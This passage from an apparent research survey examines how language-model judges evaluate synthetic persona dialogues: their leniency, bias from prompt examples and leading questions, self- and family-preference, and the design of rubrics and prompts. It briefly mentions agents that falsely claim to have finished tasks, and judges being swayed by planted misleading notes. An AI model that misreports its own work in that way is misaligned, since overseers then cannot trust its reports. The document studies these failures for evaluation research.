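A speaker in a dialogue can also claim that something happened when it didn't. Mara and her sister might talk only about the weather until Mara says, "Right, that's Mum's birthday sorted." A judge that relied on that line would pass a dialogue in which nobody planned anything. A dialogue judge may catch such a claim more easily than a computer agent's false claim, because it can read the whole conversation, while the judges in this study saw only the last few screens.

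### Judges that are stricter than people

A judge can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language-model judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%, for a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%. It sometimes rejected answers that were consistent with the official ones but less specific.

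The trivia judges made the opposite mistake, accepting vague answers that people marked wrong. One question asked for the five Tudor monarchs, and an answer that gave "Edward" and "Mary" without their numbers counted as wrong. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of the vague ones. The human raters in the legal study, however, accepted vague answers. A judge can therefore look strict or lenient depending on which standard the raters used, if its instructions don't say whether to accept vague answers.

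Judges also differ in leniency, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) define in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong acceptances. They had ten models check 600 answers to very difficult questions against reference answers, under varied instructions, and accuracy averaged 96.5%. On 124 questions where nearly all the judges agreed, leniency was 0% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. These figures show that two accurate judges can err in opposite directions. They are weak evidence of how often either judge is wrong, because the judges made few errors on these questions and the majority verdict served as the right answer. A Gemini model had also written the answers, so self-preference may have contributed to Gemini 3.7 Flash's result.

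In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges gave higher average scores than human experts did, while the fifth, GPT-5.4, gave slightly lower ones. A judge's leniency can also depend on the criterion. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge an assistant that answers questions about policies. On a scale from 0 to 2, the judge's average for correctness was 1.44, compared with 1.24 from people. For groundedness in the retrieved policy text, the averages were nearly equal, at 1.67 and 1.63, but the weighted kappa was only 0.40, so errors in both directions may have cancelled out.

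*EmplifAI* (2026) provides a little evidence from generated dialogue. It compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with crowd workers on 100 empathetic medical dialogues in Japanese. The crowd workers tended to score the judge's highest-rated models lower than the judge did, and its lowest-rated models slightly higher. Some of this would happen by chance, because the top scores in any noisy ranking are probably partly due to luck. The ratings also measured the quality of the dialogues, not whether they followed a specification.

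A judge that seems too strict may have caught a real error. In a test described in *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), an answer about accounting rules avoided the false claim the researchers were looking for, but the judge flagged it anyway. Human reviewers then found a different error in the answer. The same could happen if researchers tested only for Mara's Saturday shift and the judge failed a dialogue because Mara had forgotten her sister's missed visit.

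### What makes a judge lenient?

The most direct test of a cause concerns the sample verdicts that many judging prompts include. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether answers to questions about videos matched reference answers. The judge worked only from text. They kept the answers the same and changed the four examples in the judge's prompt. Two people labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another model settled their disagreements. On the first dataset, the human consensus passed 56.5% of the answers:

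| Examples in the prompt | Judge passes | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass, 3 fails | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 passes, 2 fails (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 passes, 2 fails (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 passes, 1 fail | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

With three passing examples, the judge's pass rate was 29.5 percentage points above the human rate on this dataset and 19.5 points above it on the other. Three failing examples barely changed the judge's pass rate. These counts give the judge a specificity of 24% with mostly passing examples, and between 54% and 62% with the other sets of examples.

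Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge was already biased towards passing dialogues, so passing examples strengthened the bias while failing ones only offset it. They didn't record the probabilities needed to test this. Only one set had mostly passing examples, and it also had a different mix of question types, although the researchers give good reasons to think this had little effect. The result may not hold for larger judges, but it is still worrying because people who write prompts often choose good examples. A developer who showed the judge three well-written dialogues and one bad one would be using the same ratio.

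A question that presupposes success, such as ConvoGen's request to explain why a conversation is grounded, could have a similar effect. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with judges that could run code and inspect files to check an agent's work. Adding a false note that an expert had already found the work complete or incomplete reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note saying there was an error had much more effect than a request to check for one.

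This supports the idea that a presupposition can distort a verdict. On four of the five datasets, though, false claims of failure reversed more correct verdicts than false claims of success did, so the effect wasn't mainly towards leniency. Telling a judge that a dialogue contains mistakes could therefore do more harm than telling it that the dialogue is grounded.

Models also don't simply agree with whatever a question suggests. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two labels and then in yes-or-no form. In English, the models shifted towards "no". GPT-4o chose the first label 63% of the time, but said "yes" only 37% of the time when asked whether that label applied. When asked whether they disagreed, so that "no" meant agreement, four of the five models still said "no" more often than they had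 originally chosen the second label. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

Another possible cause is that judges mistake fluency for fidelity. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) compared three judges on the output of 32 models and concluded that the judges wrote sophisticated critiques but based their scores on shared surface features. This fits the fluency explanation, but it doesn't show that judges wrongly pass fluent text on groundedness.

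In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish bias, where an irrelevant feature changes the verdict, from error, where the judge fails to recognise quality. To find out which would lead a judge to pass the near miss, a researcher could write a clumsy version in which Mara gushes just as much. If the judge passed the fluent version but failed the clumsy one, the problem would be bias towards fluency. If it passed both, the problem would probably be error, with the judge unable to tell that Mara was out of character.

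Surface features can also make a judge harsher. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested models that return a probability for each option without writing any text. Given two answers, a typical model picked the better one 99% of the time, but only 42% of the time after the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone. Language-model judges from 2026 were less biased. A judge with this weakness might fail Mara's gushing reply just because it is emotional, and would then also fail a character who was supposed to gush.

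The last explanation is that judges treat missing evidence as compliance. The closest evidence comes from *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), in which models with assigned personas played a game where one player proposes how to split money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Some players' reasoning discussed only the proposer and never expressed their own persona. People marked this down, but the judge often called it perfectly consistent because accepting the offer broke no rule. This analysis covered selected disagreements, so it shows that the mistake occurs but not how common it is.

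### Attributes that never come up

Mara is 58, but a short phone call about a birthday lunch may give no hint of her age. Should a judge that is asked whether the dialogue fits her age pass it, fail it or answer "not applicable"?

The choice can change a score dramatically. Suppose a specification lists eight attributes, and a dialogue expresses three correctly, contradicts one and says nothing about the other four:

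| Rule for unexpressed attributes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |
| Fail | 3 of 8 | 37.5% |
| Not applicable | 3 of 4 | 75% |

If a judge passes persona attributes that never come up, it rewards vagueness, and the sisters who discuss only the weather get full marks for all of those attributes. Failing them instead rewards forced mentions, such as Mara announcing her age to a sister who has known her all her life. "Not applicable" seems the best answer for her age, because the dialogue provides no evidence either way. The score should then be reported with the number of attributes the dialogue expressed, since passing one out of one means much less than passing seven out of seven.

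But that answer shouldn't excuse everything that is missing. A call in which the sisters never plan the birthday still fails on the situation. Mara's bluntness can usually be judged, because almost any line she speaks shows something of her manner. If she says only "Hello" before the line goes dead, there is too little to judge, but in a call of normal length, a neutral Mara isn't blunt, and a judge should not pass her just because no line is openly warm.

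ConvoGen's judge couldn't answer "not applicable". Most of the short conversations it rated probably didn't reveal every speaker's age, so many of its high scores for age may mean only that nothing in the conversation conflicted with the age in the persona.

Human raters and the judge need the same rule for attributes that the dialogue doesn't express. If the raters fail these attributes and the judge passes them, the judge will look lenient even when both have understood the dialogue in the same way.

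### Making a judge less lenient

Balancing the examples in the prompt takes little effort, and in Ahmad and colleagues' test it brought the judge's inflated pass rate close to the human one. The judge still got 69 or 82 of the 200 verdicts wrong, depending on the set. A realistic pass rate is therefore not enough to show that a judge passes the right dialogues.

In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, more detailed instructions also reduced the share of errors that were wrong acceptances, from 81.3% with a minimal prompt to 52.4% with a long one. Accuracy hardly changed. The long prompt added principles, a reasoning procedure and more examples at once, so it's unclear which of them mattered.

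There is little evidence that asking the judge to look for violations corrects for a leading question. Sun and colleagues propose telling judges to verify that a task is complete, but leave testing this to future work. Brown and colleagues tested a prompt that required specific evidence for each requirement before a pass. It reduced the share of correct verdicts that a misleading note reversed only from 18% to 16%, while a one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced it to 5%. These tests measured how well judges resist a misleading note, not how lenient they are without one.

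The wording of such a request could also backfire. If a judge tends to answer "no", as Braun's models did in English, "Does any line break character?" would make it more lenient, and "Does Mara stay in character throughout?" would make it stricter. A developer could test both questions on dialogues with known answers. Either question is safer than telling the judge that the dialogue contains an error, given how false claims of failure affected Brown and colleagues' judges.

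Judges tend to miss the same things, which limits the benefit of using several. Sun and colleagues found that a majority vote among three top judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. In Jain and colleagues' study, a majority vote among 14 judges caught 19.2% of invalid feedback. When four votes were enough to reject an item, the judges caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback.

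At those rates, the veto would remove more valid items than invalid ones, because only 453 of the roughly 5,970 labelled items were invalid. It would remove about 250 valid items and 140 invalid ones. Losing valid dialogues may be acceptable when a generator can easily write more, but more than 300 invalid items would remain. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find out that four was the best number of votes.

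Training can correct the lean toward passing more directly. Sun and colleagues trained their own judges on nearly 100,000 examples, keeping only records on which several strong judges had agreed, and then trained them further to catch false claims of success. The larger judge had almost no lean on the full test, with a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 86.2%, but its specificity fell to 60.1% on the hard records. Doing the same for dialogue would need many reliably labelled dialogues that narrowly fail.

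## Do judges favour text from their own model or its relatives?

Many judges favour text from their own model or its relatives, though some rate their own model's text more harshly than other models' text, and crude measurements have exaggerated the bias. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate text from itself or its model family more than it overrates text from unrelated models. It is a particular worry in synthetic dialogue because developers often use one company's models throughout. In ConvoGen, for example, GPT-4o wrote the specifications and GPT-4o mini judged the conversations.

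No published study appears to have tested whether judges favour text from their own model family when they rate a dialogue against a persona. The evidence comes from other tasks, such as following instructions, writing code, giving medical advice and handling complaints, so applying it to groundedness is an inference.

### Separating self-preference from quality and leniency

A judge may give its own model's dialogues higher scores than another model's simply because its model is better at keeping Mara blunt. To rule this out, a researcher can look only at dialogues that failed and count how many the judge wrongly passed. But a high count doesn't by itself show favouritism, because a lenient judge passes bad dialogues whoever wrote them.

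Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, deal with both problems by using a ratio. If $O(J,G)$ is the share of generator $G$'s failures that judge $J$ wrongly passes, the ratio for judge $J$ is

$$R_J = \frac{O(J,J)}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{G \in S} O(J,G)},$$

where $S$ is the set of generators from other model families. A judge that passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. A judge that passes 60% of both has a ratio of 1.0, so it is very lenient but not self-preferring. For family preference, the numerator becomes the judge's average rate for its relatives, such as smaller models in the same series.

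The ratio depends partly on how lenient the judge is in general, so it is hard to interpret without the two rates used to calculate it. A judge that wrongly passes 80% of unrelated models' failures can have a ratio of at most 1.25, because it can't pass more than 100% of its own model's failures, while a judge that passes only 1% of unrelated models' failures could have a ratio as high as 100.

### Twelve judges on three benchmarks

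Pombal and colleagues had 12 models write answers and judge one another's. The judges gave a yes-or-no verdict on one criterion at a time. For two of the three benchmarks, a program could determine the right verdict. IFEval has 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as avoiding commas. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and each test that the code should pass counted as a criterion. The third benchmark, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 criteria written by people, many of them subjective. These are the ratios for each judge's own answers:

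| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 | 2.21 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
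| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 1.17 | 0.80 |

On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found 11 of the 12 ratios above 1, but only two were statistically distinguishable from 1. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 comes from wrongly passing 7 of its own 32 failures, so one or two different verdicts could change it a lot. Eight judges had ratios clearly above 1 on LiveCodeBench, while on HealthBench six were clearly above 1 and four clearly below. The highest ratios were on code, where each test has a definite result, so objective criteria evidently don't prevent self-preference.

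Llama 4 Maverick favoured its own code but judged its own medical answers more harshly than other models'. A judge's self-preference on one task is therefore a poor guide to its preference on another, and these ratios may not hold for dialogue.

Judges also tended to favour text from related models. On IFEval, the family version of the ratio was above 1 for all 12 judges, though usually only slightly.

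On IFEval, self-preference was also much stronger when a judge chose between two answers than when it scored one answer or checked it against criteria, two formats that were about equally affected. This comparison left out GPT-5 and the Claude models to save money. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge may identify its own answer more easily when another model's is next to it. But judges in the personal-assistant tests described earlier also spotted errors more easily when they saw two replies together. Choosing between two answers therefore seems best suited to comparing generators that are unrelated to the judge.

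Pombal and colleagues measured how self-preference affects final scores by comparing each judge's HealthBench scores with reference scores, after subtracting the judge's average leniency. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points and Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9. The larger figure probably overstates the bias, because four unrelated judges from the Llama and Qwen families also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points. No unrelated judge overrated GPT-5 by more than 2 points. A bias of 4 or 5 points could easily decide which of two strong models ranks first.

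### Why GPT-5's ratio reached 20

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failed tests (38.0%), 20 times its average rate of 1.9% for unrelated models. If it had wrongly passed 5% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio would have been below 8 with no change in how it treated its own code. Llama 4 Scout had a ratio of only 1.17, but it wrongly passed 79% of its own failures and 68% of other models'.

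The small denominator exaggerates GPT-5's bias but doesn't create it, since the gap between its two rates was 36 percentage points, the largest of any judge. But the exact size of that gap is less certain than it looks. Each problem had about 32 tests on average, so the 337 failures may come from a few dozen programs, and misreading one program could produce many wrong verdicts.

GPT-5's failures may also be harder to spot, because a strong programmer tends to make subtle mistakes. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped answers by how often the 12 judges assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 or 15 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next. In the easiest group, GPT-5 wrongly passed none of its own failures. They also compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3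 235B. Difficulty seems to explain some of the ratio of 20, but not all of it.

Even the remainder may not be a preference for a particular author. A model that misunderstands a programming problem will write faulty code, and it may misunderstand the problem again when it judges that code. Similarly, a model that takes "blunt" to mean honest but affectionate could write the near miss in which Mara gushes about Saturday, then pass it for the same reason. Hiding who wrote the dialogue wouldn't help in that case, but a judge from another model family might interpret "blunt" differently.

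### When a vote of judges stands in for the truth

HealthBench did not supply correct verdicts for these answers, so Pombal and colleagues instead used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family. The HealthBench ratios therefore measure disagreement with that vote rather than error.

Using a panel's vote as the reference can hide self-preference, because if a judge on the panel wrongly passes its own answer and two other members agree, the wrong verdict becomes the reference and the judge appears to be right. When Pombal and colleagues excluded each judge's model family from the vote, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. The other ten judges' ratios changed by at most 0.02.

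Comparing judges with a panel's majority vote can also make a judge appear to favour its own text when it doesn't. GPT-5 wrote the highest-scoring answers on HealthBench. If it correctly passed one of its own answers that most of the panel had misunderstood, the calculation would count this as self-preference. Only human labels could show how often that happened.

### How much bias survives stricter controls?

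Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most earlier measurements confused self-preference with difficulty. They reproduced four earlier studies using 16 models. For each question on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, they measured how likely the judge was to prefer its own answer anyway. They then replaced that answer with another model's, also worse than the reference, and measured again. Self-preference is the difference:

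$$\Delta = P(\text{prefers own worse answer}) - P(\text{prefers another model's worse answer}).$$

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0% and other models' wrong answers about 43%, leaving a self-preference of 19.3 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same comparison reduced the apparent bias from 35.5% to 0.3 points. Across all the experiments, it removed an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

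The earlier studies counted every vote for the judge's own worse answer as self-preference, although any imperfect judge sometimes votes for a worse answer. The 89.6% figure reflects a correction for this. Most of the correction doesn't apply to Pombal and colleagues' ratio, which already compares how a judge treats its own failures with how it treats other models' failures. Roytburg and colleagues also conclude that some self-preference is real, especially in the larger Qwen models.

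Another approach is to compare the judge with other judges. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B judge each other's answers as well as their own. Qwen preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, while the combined verdict of three unrelated judges favoured them 54.5% of the time, so by that standard Qwen underrated its own answers. Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, so a comparison with Llama alone would have suggested that Qwen was slightly biased towards itself.

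Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove quality differences by selecting pairs of answers that two other judges had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale. For each of 20 models, they compared how often it chose its own answer with a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer in similar pairs written by other models. A choice counted only if the model made it with the answers in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19.3% of the time, against 42.2%. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured those of other models.

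The paired answers were probably less equal in quality than intended. The two judges that scored them differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap allowed within a pair. If the judges overrated Claude's answers, for example, Claude would seem to undervalue its own answers when it was correctly choosing the better one. Still, only large errors of this kind could explain gaps of 20 or 30 percentage points.

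### Preference for a family's answers

The clearest evidence of family preference comes from *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026). The study used two sizes of model from each of four families, so that no model judged its own answers. A judge from each family compared every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements.

This table shows how often each family's answers won, with half a point for a tie or a verdict that reversed when the order changed:

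| Family | Win rate from its own family's judge | Average from the other three judges | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

The table compares how different judges score the same answers, which separates a judge's bias from the quality of the answers. Comparing a single judge's scores for its own family and for others would understate Yi's bias and overstate Qwen's. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers a win rate of 49.7%, close to the 50.1% average it gave other families' answers, but Yi's answers were the weakest, and the other judges gave them a win rate of only 42.1%. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 16 points more than other families' answers, but more than half of that gap reflects the strength of the answers.

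To check whether differences in quality explained the family preference, Awuni and colleagues had people compare some of the answers without knowing which model had written them. Accounting for their choices didn't reduce the preference. The two people whose labels were used agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48), so some differences in quality could have gone unnoticed. But 55.4% of the judges' verdicts reversed when the answers changed places, and counting these as half a win each may have hidden some family preference.

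### What might cause it?

One explanation is that judges recognise their own text. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own answers that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. The other two benchmarks showed a smaller difference in the same direction. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the bias. A judge might claim code as its own because the code looks correct, and then pass it for the same reason.

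*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of believed authorship. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements, such as an event or a character, from a fixed list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. Because the elements were already written, a judge couldn't recognise a model's wording.

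Judges gave selections an average score of about 4.9 when a label described them as the judge's own, and about 4.5 when it attributed them to another language model. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, and the gap was almost the same whether or not the label was true. Compared with their scores without labels, judges tended to raise scores for work labelled as their own and lower them for work labelled as another model's.

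Without labels, the self-preference largely disappeared once Chae and colleagues accounted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was. That result required leaving out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. A second analysis with all ten judges also found no significant self-preference, although the judges varied widely. The models' selections did differ in recognisable ways, since a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Familiar content alone therefore didn't produce a consistent bias, which suggests that wording matters.

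The second explanation is that judges may prefer familiar wording, meaning text to which they assign high probability. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, judges assigned about twice as much probability, on average, to tokens in their own family's answers as to tokens in other families' answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured family preference by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because answers from the same family have other things in common too.

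Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, with little change in meaning. The self-preference of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, which has no instruction training, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. This is better evidence that wording contributes to self-preference, though rewriting also makes it harder for a judge to recognise its own answers.

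Pombal and colleagues' results show that familiarity doesn't fully explain why judges favour text from their own model or its relatives. When they compared only the quarter of code that was most predictable to each judge, the ratio was still 1.48. It was close to 1 for the equivalent quarter of HealthBench and IFEval answers.

The third explanation is shared training data, which could also explain preferences between models from officially separate families. When Chen and colleagues trained two different models on the same data, both became less biased towards themselves, presumably because their answers became more alike. Pombal and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that judges favour models trained on text the judges generated. A GPT judge might therefore favour a small dialogue model trained on GPT-written conversations, even if the model has an unrelated name and maker.

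These explanations overlap. Models with similar training data tend to write alike, which makes their text more predictable to each other and easier for a judge to mistake for its own. The evidence doesn't show how much each explanation contributes, and this may differ between judges.

### Can a panel remove the bias?

A panel lets judges from other families outvote one that favours its own. Pombal and colleagues combined the verdicts of five judges, one from each family, and recalculated the ratios for each member's answers. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's code and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The panel significantly reduced self-preference for four of its five members. On IFEval, the changes were smaller and could have been due to chance.

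The remaining ratio of 4.18 can't come from GPT-5's vote alone. A wrong verdict needed three votes out of five, so at least two judges from other families must have made the same mistake each time. Much of the ratio therefore probably arose because GPT-5's errors were hard to spot, not because any judge preferred its own code.

Pombal and colleagues also looked at criteria that every generator had failed, where any pass was a mistake. The judges made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. Across 2,497 possible panels, those with more accurate members tended to have members with higher self-preference ratios, so choosing accurate judges doesn't guarantee unbiased ones. This comparison averaged the members' individual ratios, so it doesn't show how biased each panel's combined verdict would be.

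Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, found that judges' ratings of their own answers to one set of questions ranged from 38% below to 90% above the average rating from the other judges. They trained a small program to adjust each judge's ratings towards the consensus. On a separate set of 100 prompts, the adjustment raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. It also made some of the more accurate judges slightly less accurate, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it could reinforce a bias that most of the judges share.

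The mix of model families on a panel of judges can also change the result. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes changed when they altered the mix from a panel that gave four families equal weight. For synthetic dialogue, the safest panel would leave out the generator's family, since even one biased vote can decide a close case.

### When one family writes and judges the dialogue

The closest test on generated dialogue is *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026). Seven models played customer-service agents dealing with complaints, and GPT-5 usually played the customer. Four judges then rated how fairly the agent had treated the customer. To allow for differences in strictness, the researchers put each judge's scores on a common scale before comparing them with the other three judges'.

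Every judge gave its largest relative bonus to its own model: 0.27 standard deviations for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.09 for GPT-5. These effects are modest. All four judges ranked GPT-5 first and DeepSeek-V4-Pro second, and they differed only slightly on the lower places. Self-preference of this size may not affect the ranking when generators differ clearly, but it could easily reverse a close result.

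The judges rated how well the service agent handled complaints, not whether a speaker fitted a persona. Ng and colleagues used human raters to check whether the simulated customers fitted their personas. The service agent also wrote only one side of each conversation. Self-preference could be stronger when a single generator writes both sides, because a related judge would be rating more text like its own.

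Bias may also enter through the source specification. Suppose GPT models write Mara's persona, generate her phone call and judge the result. The judge may favour a dialogue that echoes the persona's phrasing because that phrasing is familiar to it. It may also share the other two models' assumptions about how a blunt retired nurse talks, and so rate Mara as convincing when a human rater might not. Using a judge from a different family addresses only part of this, because the specification and the dialogue would still share the same assumptions.

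The wording of the criteria might also affect self-preference. Some HealthBench criteria describe faults, so an answer loses points for meeting them. Pombal and colleagues found that these were more prone to self-preference than criteria describing something good, but the effect was small, with an odds ratio of 1.08. "Does this dialogue contradict the persona?" is also a fault criterion. If a judge would otherwise miss 30% of the faults in its own model's dialogues, an increase of that size would raise the figure to about 32%. When choosing the wording, the risk that a judge tends to answer "no" to any question, discussed earlier, is probably a greater concern.

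Self-preference was stronger for some subjects. For the communication theme, the odds ratio was 6.5, but the plausible range ran from about 1.1 to 38. Criteria that rated the quality of communication showed no extra self-preference. It is therefore too early to conclude that judges are especially biased about style, though one might expect such bias on something as subjective as Mara's manner of speaking.

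A simple precaution is to keep authorship out of the judge's prompt. The labels in Chae and colleagues' experiment were only a few words long, such as "your own selection". A developer who asks a model to write a dialogue and then rate it in the same chat gives it much the same information. Starting a new chat removes that cue, but the wording will still be familiar to the model.

Published scores for text from a single generator usually can't show whether a judge favours its own model's text. In DuplexDrama, Gemini gave its own scripts a lower average score than DeepSeek gave them. This doesn't rule out self-preference, because Gemini could be the stricter judge and still favour its own scripts over other models', and there were no other models' scripts to compare them with.

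A better test would have two families each write dialogues from the same specifications and each judge all of them. People would decide which dialogues had failed. Suppose the judges wrongly passed these shares of the failures:

| | Failures by family A | Failures by family B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from family A | 40% | 30% |
| Judge from family B | 20% | 25% |

Judge A passes 10 points more of A's failures than of B's, while judge B passes 5 points fewer of A's than of B's. If A's near misses were simply harder to spot, both judges should pass more of them. The 15-point difference suggests family preference, although it doesn't show which judge is responsible. Judge A is also more lenient overall, but that isn't evidence of self-preference. Adding a judge from a third family would show how the two sets of failures compare for a judge related to neither model.

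Researchers could also run this test on dialogues with planted errors, but they would have to plant the errors by hand or with a model from an unrelated family. If family A's model rewrote B's dialogues to make Mara gush, some of the text would be A's, and judge A might favour it for that reason.

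## How much does the verdict depend on how the judge is asked and which judge is used?

Changing the prompt or the judge can reverse individual verdicts and shift average scores considerably, but it often has less effect on which generator ranks first. A developer who only compares two generators can therefore tolerate more of this variation than one who reports that 95% of dialogues are grounded. Most of the evidence comes from essays, chatbot replies and role-play, not from synthetic dialogue checked against a full specification.

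### One score or several questions?

When a judge gives one overall score, readers can't see how much each quality counted. *TRACE BENCH* (2026), a role-play benchmark from the Chinese technology company Kuaishou, uses the term "criterion entanglement" for the problem of fluency, helpfulness, length, theatricality and fidelity to the persona merging into a single impression. A judge asked only how well a dialogue portrays Mara might prefer the gushing near miss because it is longer and livelier than "Saturday. One o'clock. Turn up this time."

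The paper doesn't measure how much entanglement affects judges, but its leaderboard shows that mixing criteria can give equally consistent models different overall scores. Character consistency makes up 45% of a model's overall score, and the rest comes from language quality, length, variety and memory. Two models, M2-HER and Ministral-3-14B, have the same consistency score, 87.82, but overall scores of 91.03 and 78.55. Readers can see this because the benchmark publishes consistency scores separately, but they couldn't recover such scores from a judge's general impression.

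Asking for several scores in one prompt only partly solves this, because a general impression can still make the scores more alike, which psychologists call a halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the effect in Portuguese-language exam essays as the correlation that remained between a judge's five sub-scores after a statistical model accounted for essay quality and the judge's strictness. When six inexpensive judges scored each skill in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. A weaker halo effect doesn't necessarily mean more accurate scores, and Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the effect is stronger in LLM judges than in trained human raters.

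*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether judges are more accurate when given criteria one per call or all in one call. Three judges applied the same criteria both ways to nine sets of human-labelled material, including persona-based chat. Accuracy differed clearly in only 4 of the 27 comparisons, and each method was ahead in two of them. But 12% to 24% of individual verdicts differed between the two methods, depending on the judge. Some of this was noise, since repeating an identical prompt on a sample changed 7% to 14% of verdicts.

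The choice may therefore have little effect on an average score but a large effect on which dialogues a filter keeps. Separate calls required almost five times as many requests, but for two of the judges they cost only about 1.8 times as much.

### What a dialogue-level average hides

Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, divide a text into sentences and have GPT-4o score each one from 1 to 5 on a personality trait. They then calculate the share of sentences that fall in the persona's target range, which they call atomic accuracy:

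$$\text{ACC}_{\text{atom}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[s_i \text{ is in the target range}].$$

A second measure, internal consistency, falls as the scores spread out. On a scale from 1 to 5 it is

$$\text{IC}_{\text{atom}} = 1 - \frac{\text{SD}(s_1,\dots,s_n)}{2},$$

where SD is the standard deviation. A third measure compares the distributions of sentence scores when a generator writes repeatedly from the same prompt.

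Suppose Mara has ten sentences in each of two dialogues, and a judge scores them for bluntness. Shin and colleagues' range for a high trait level starts at 3.67.

| | Sentence scores | Average | Atomic accuracy | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady Mara | Eight 4s, two 5s | 4.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Erratic Mara | Eight 5s, two 1s | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

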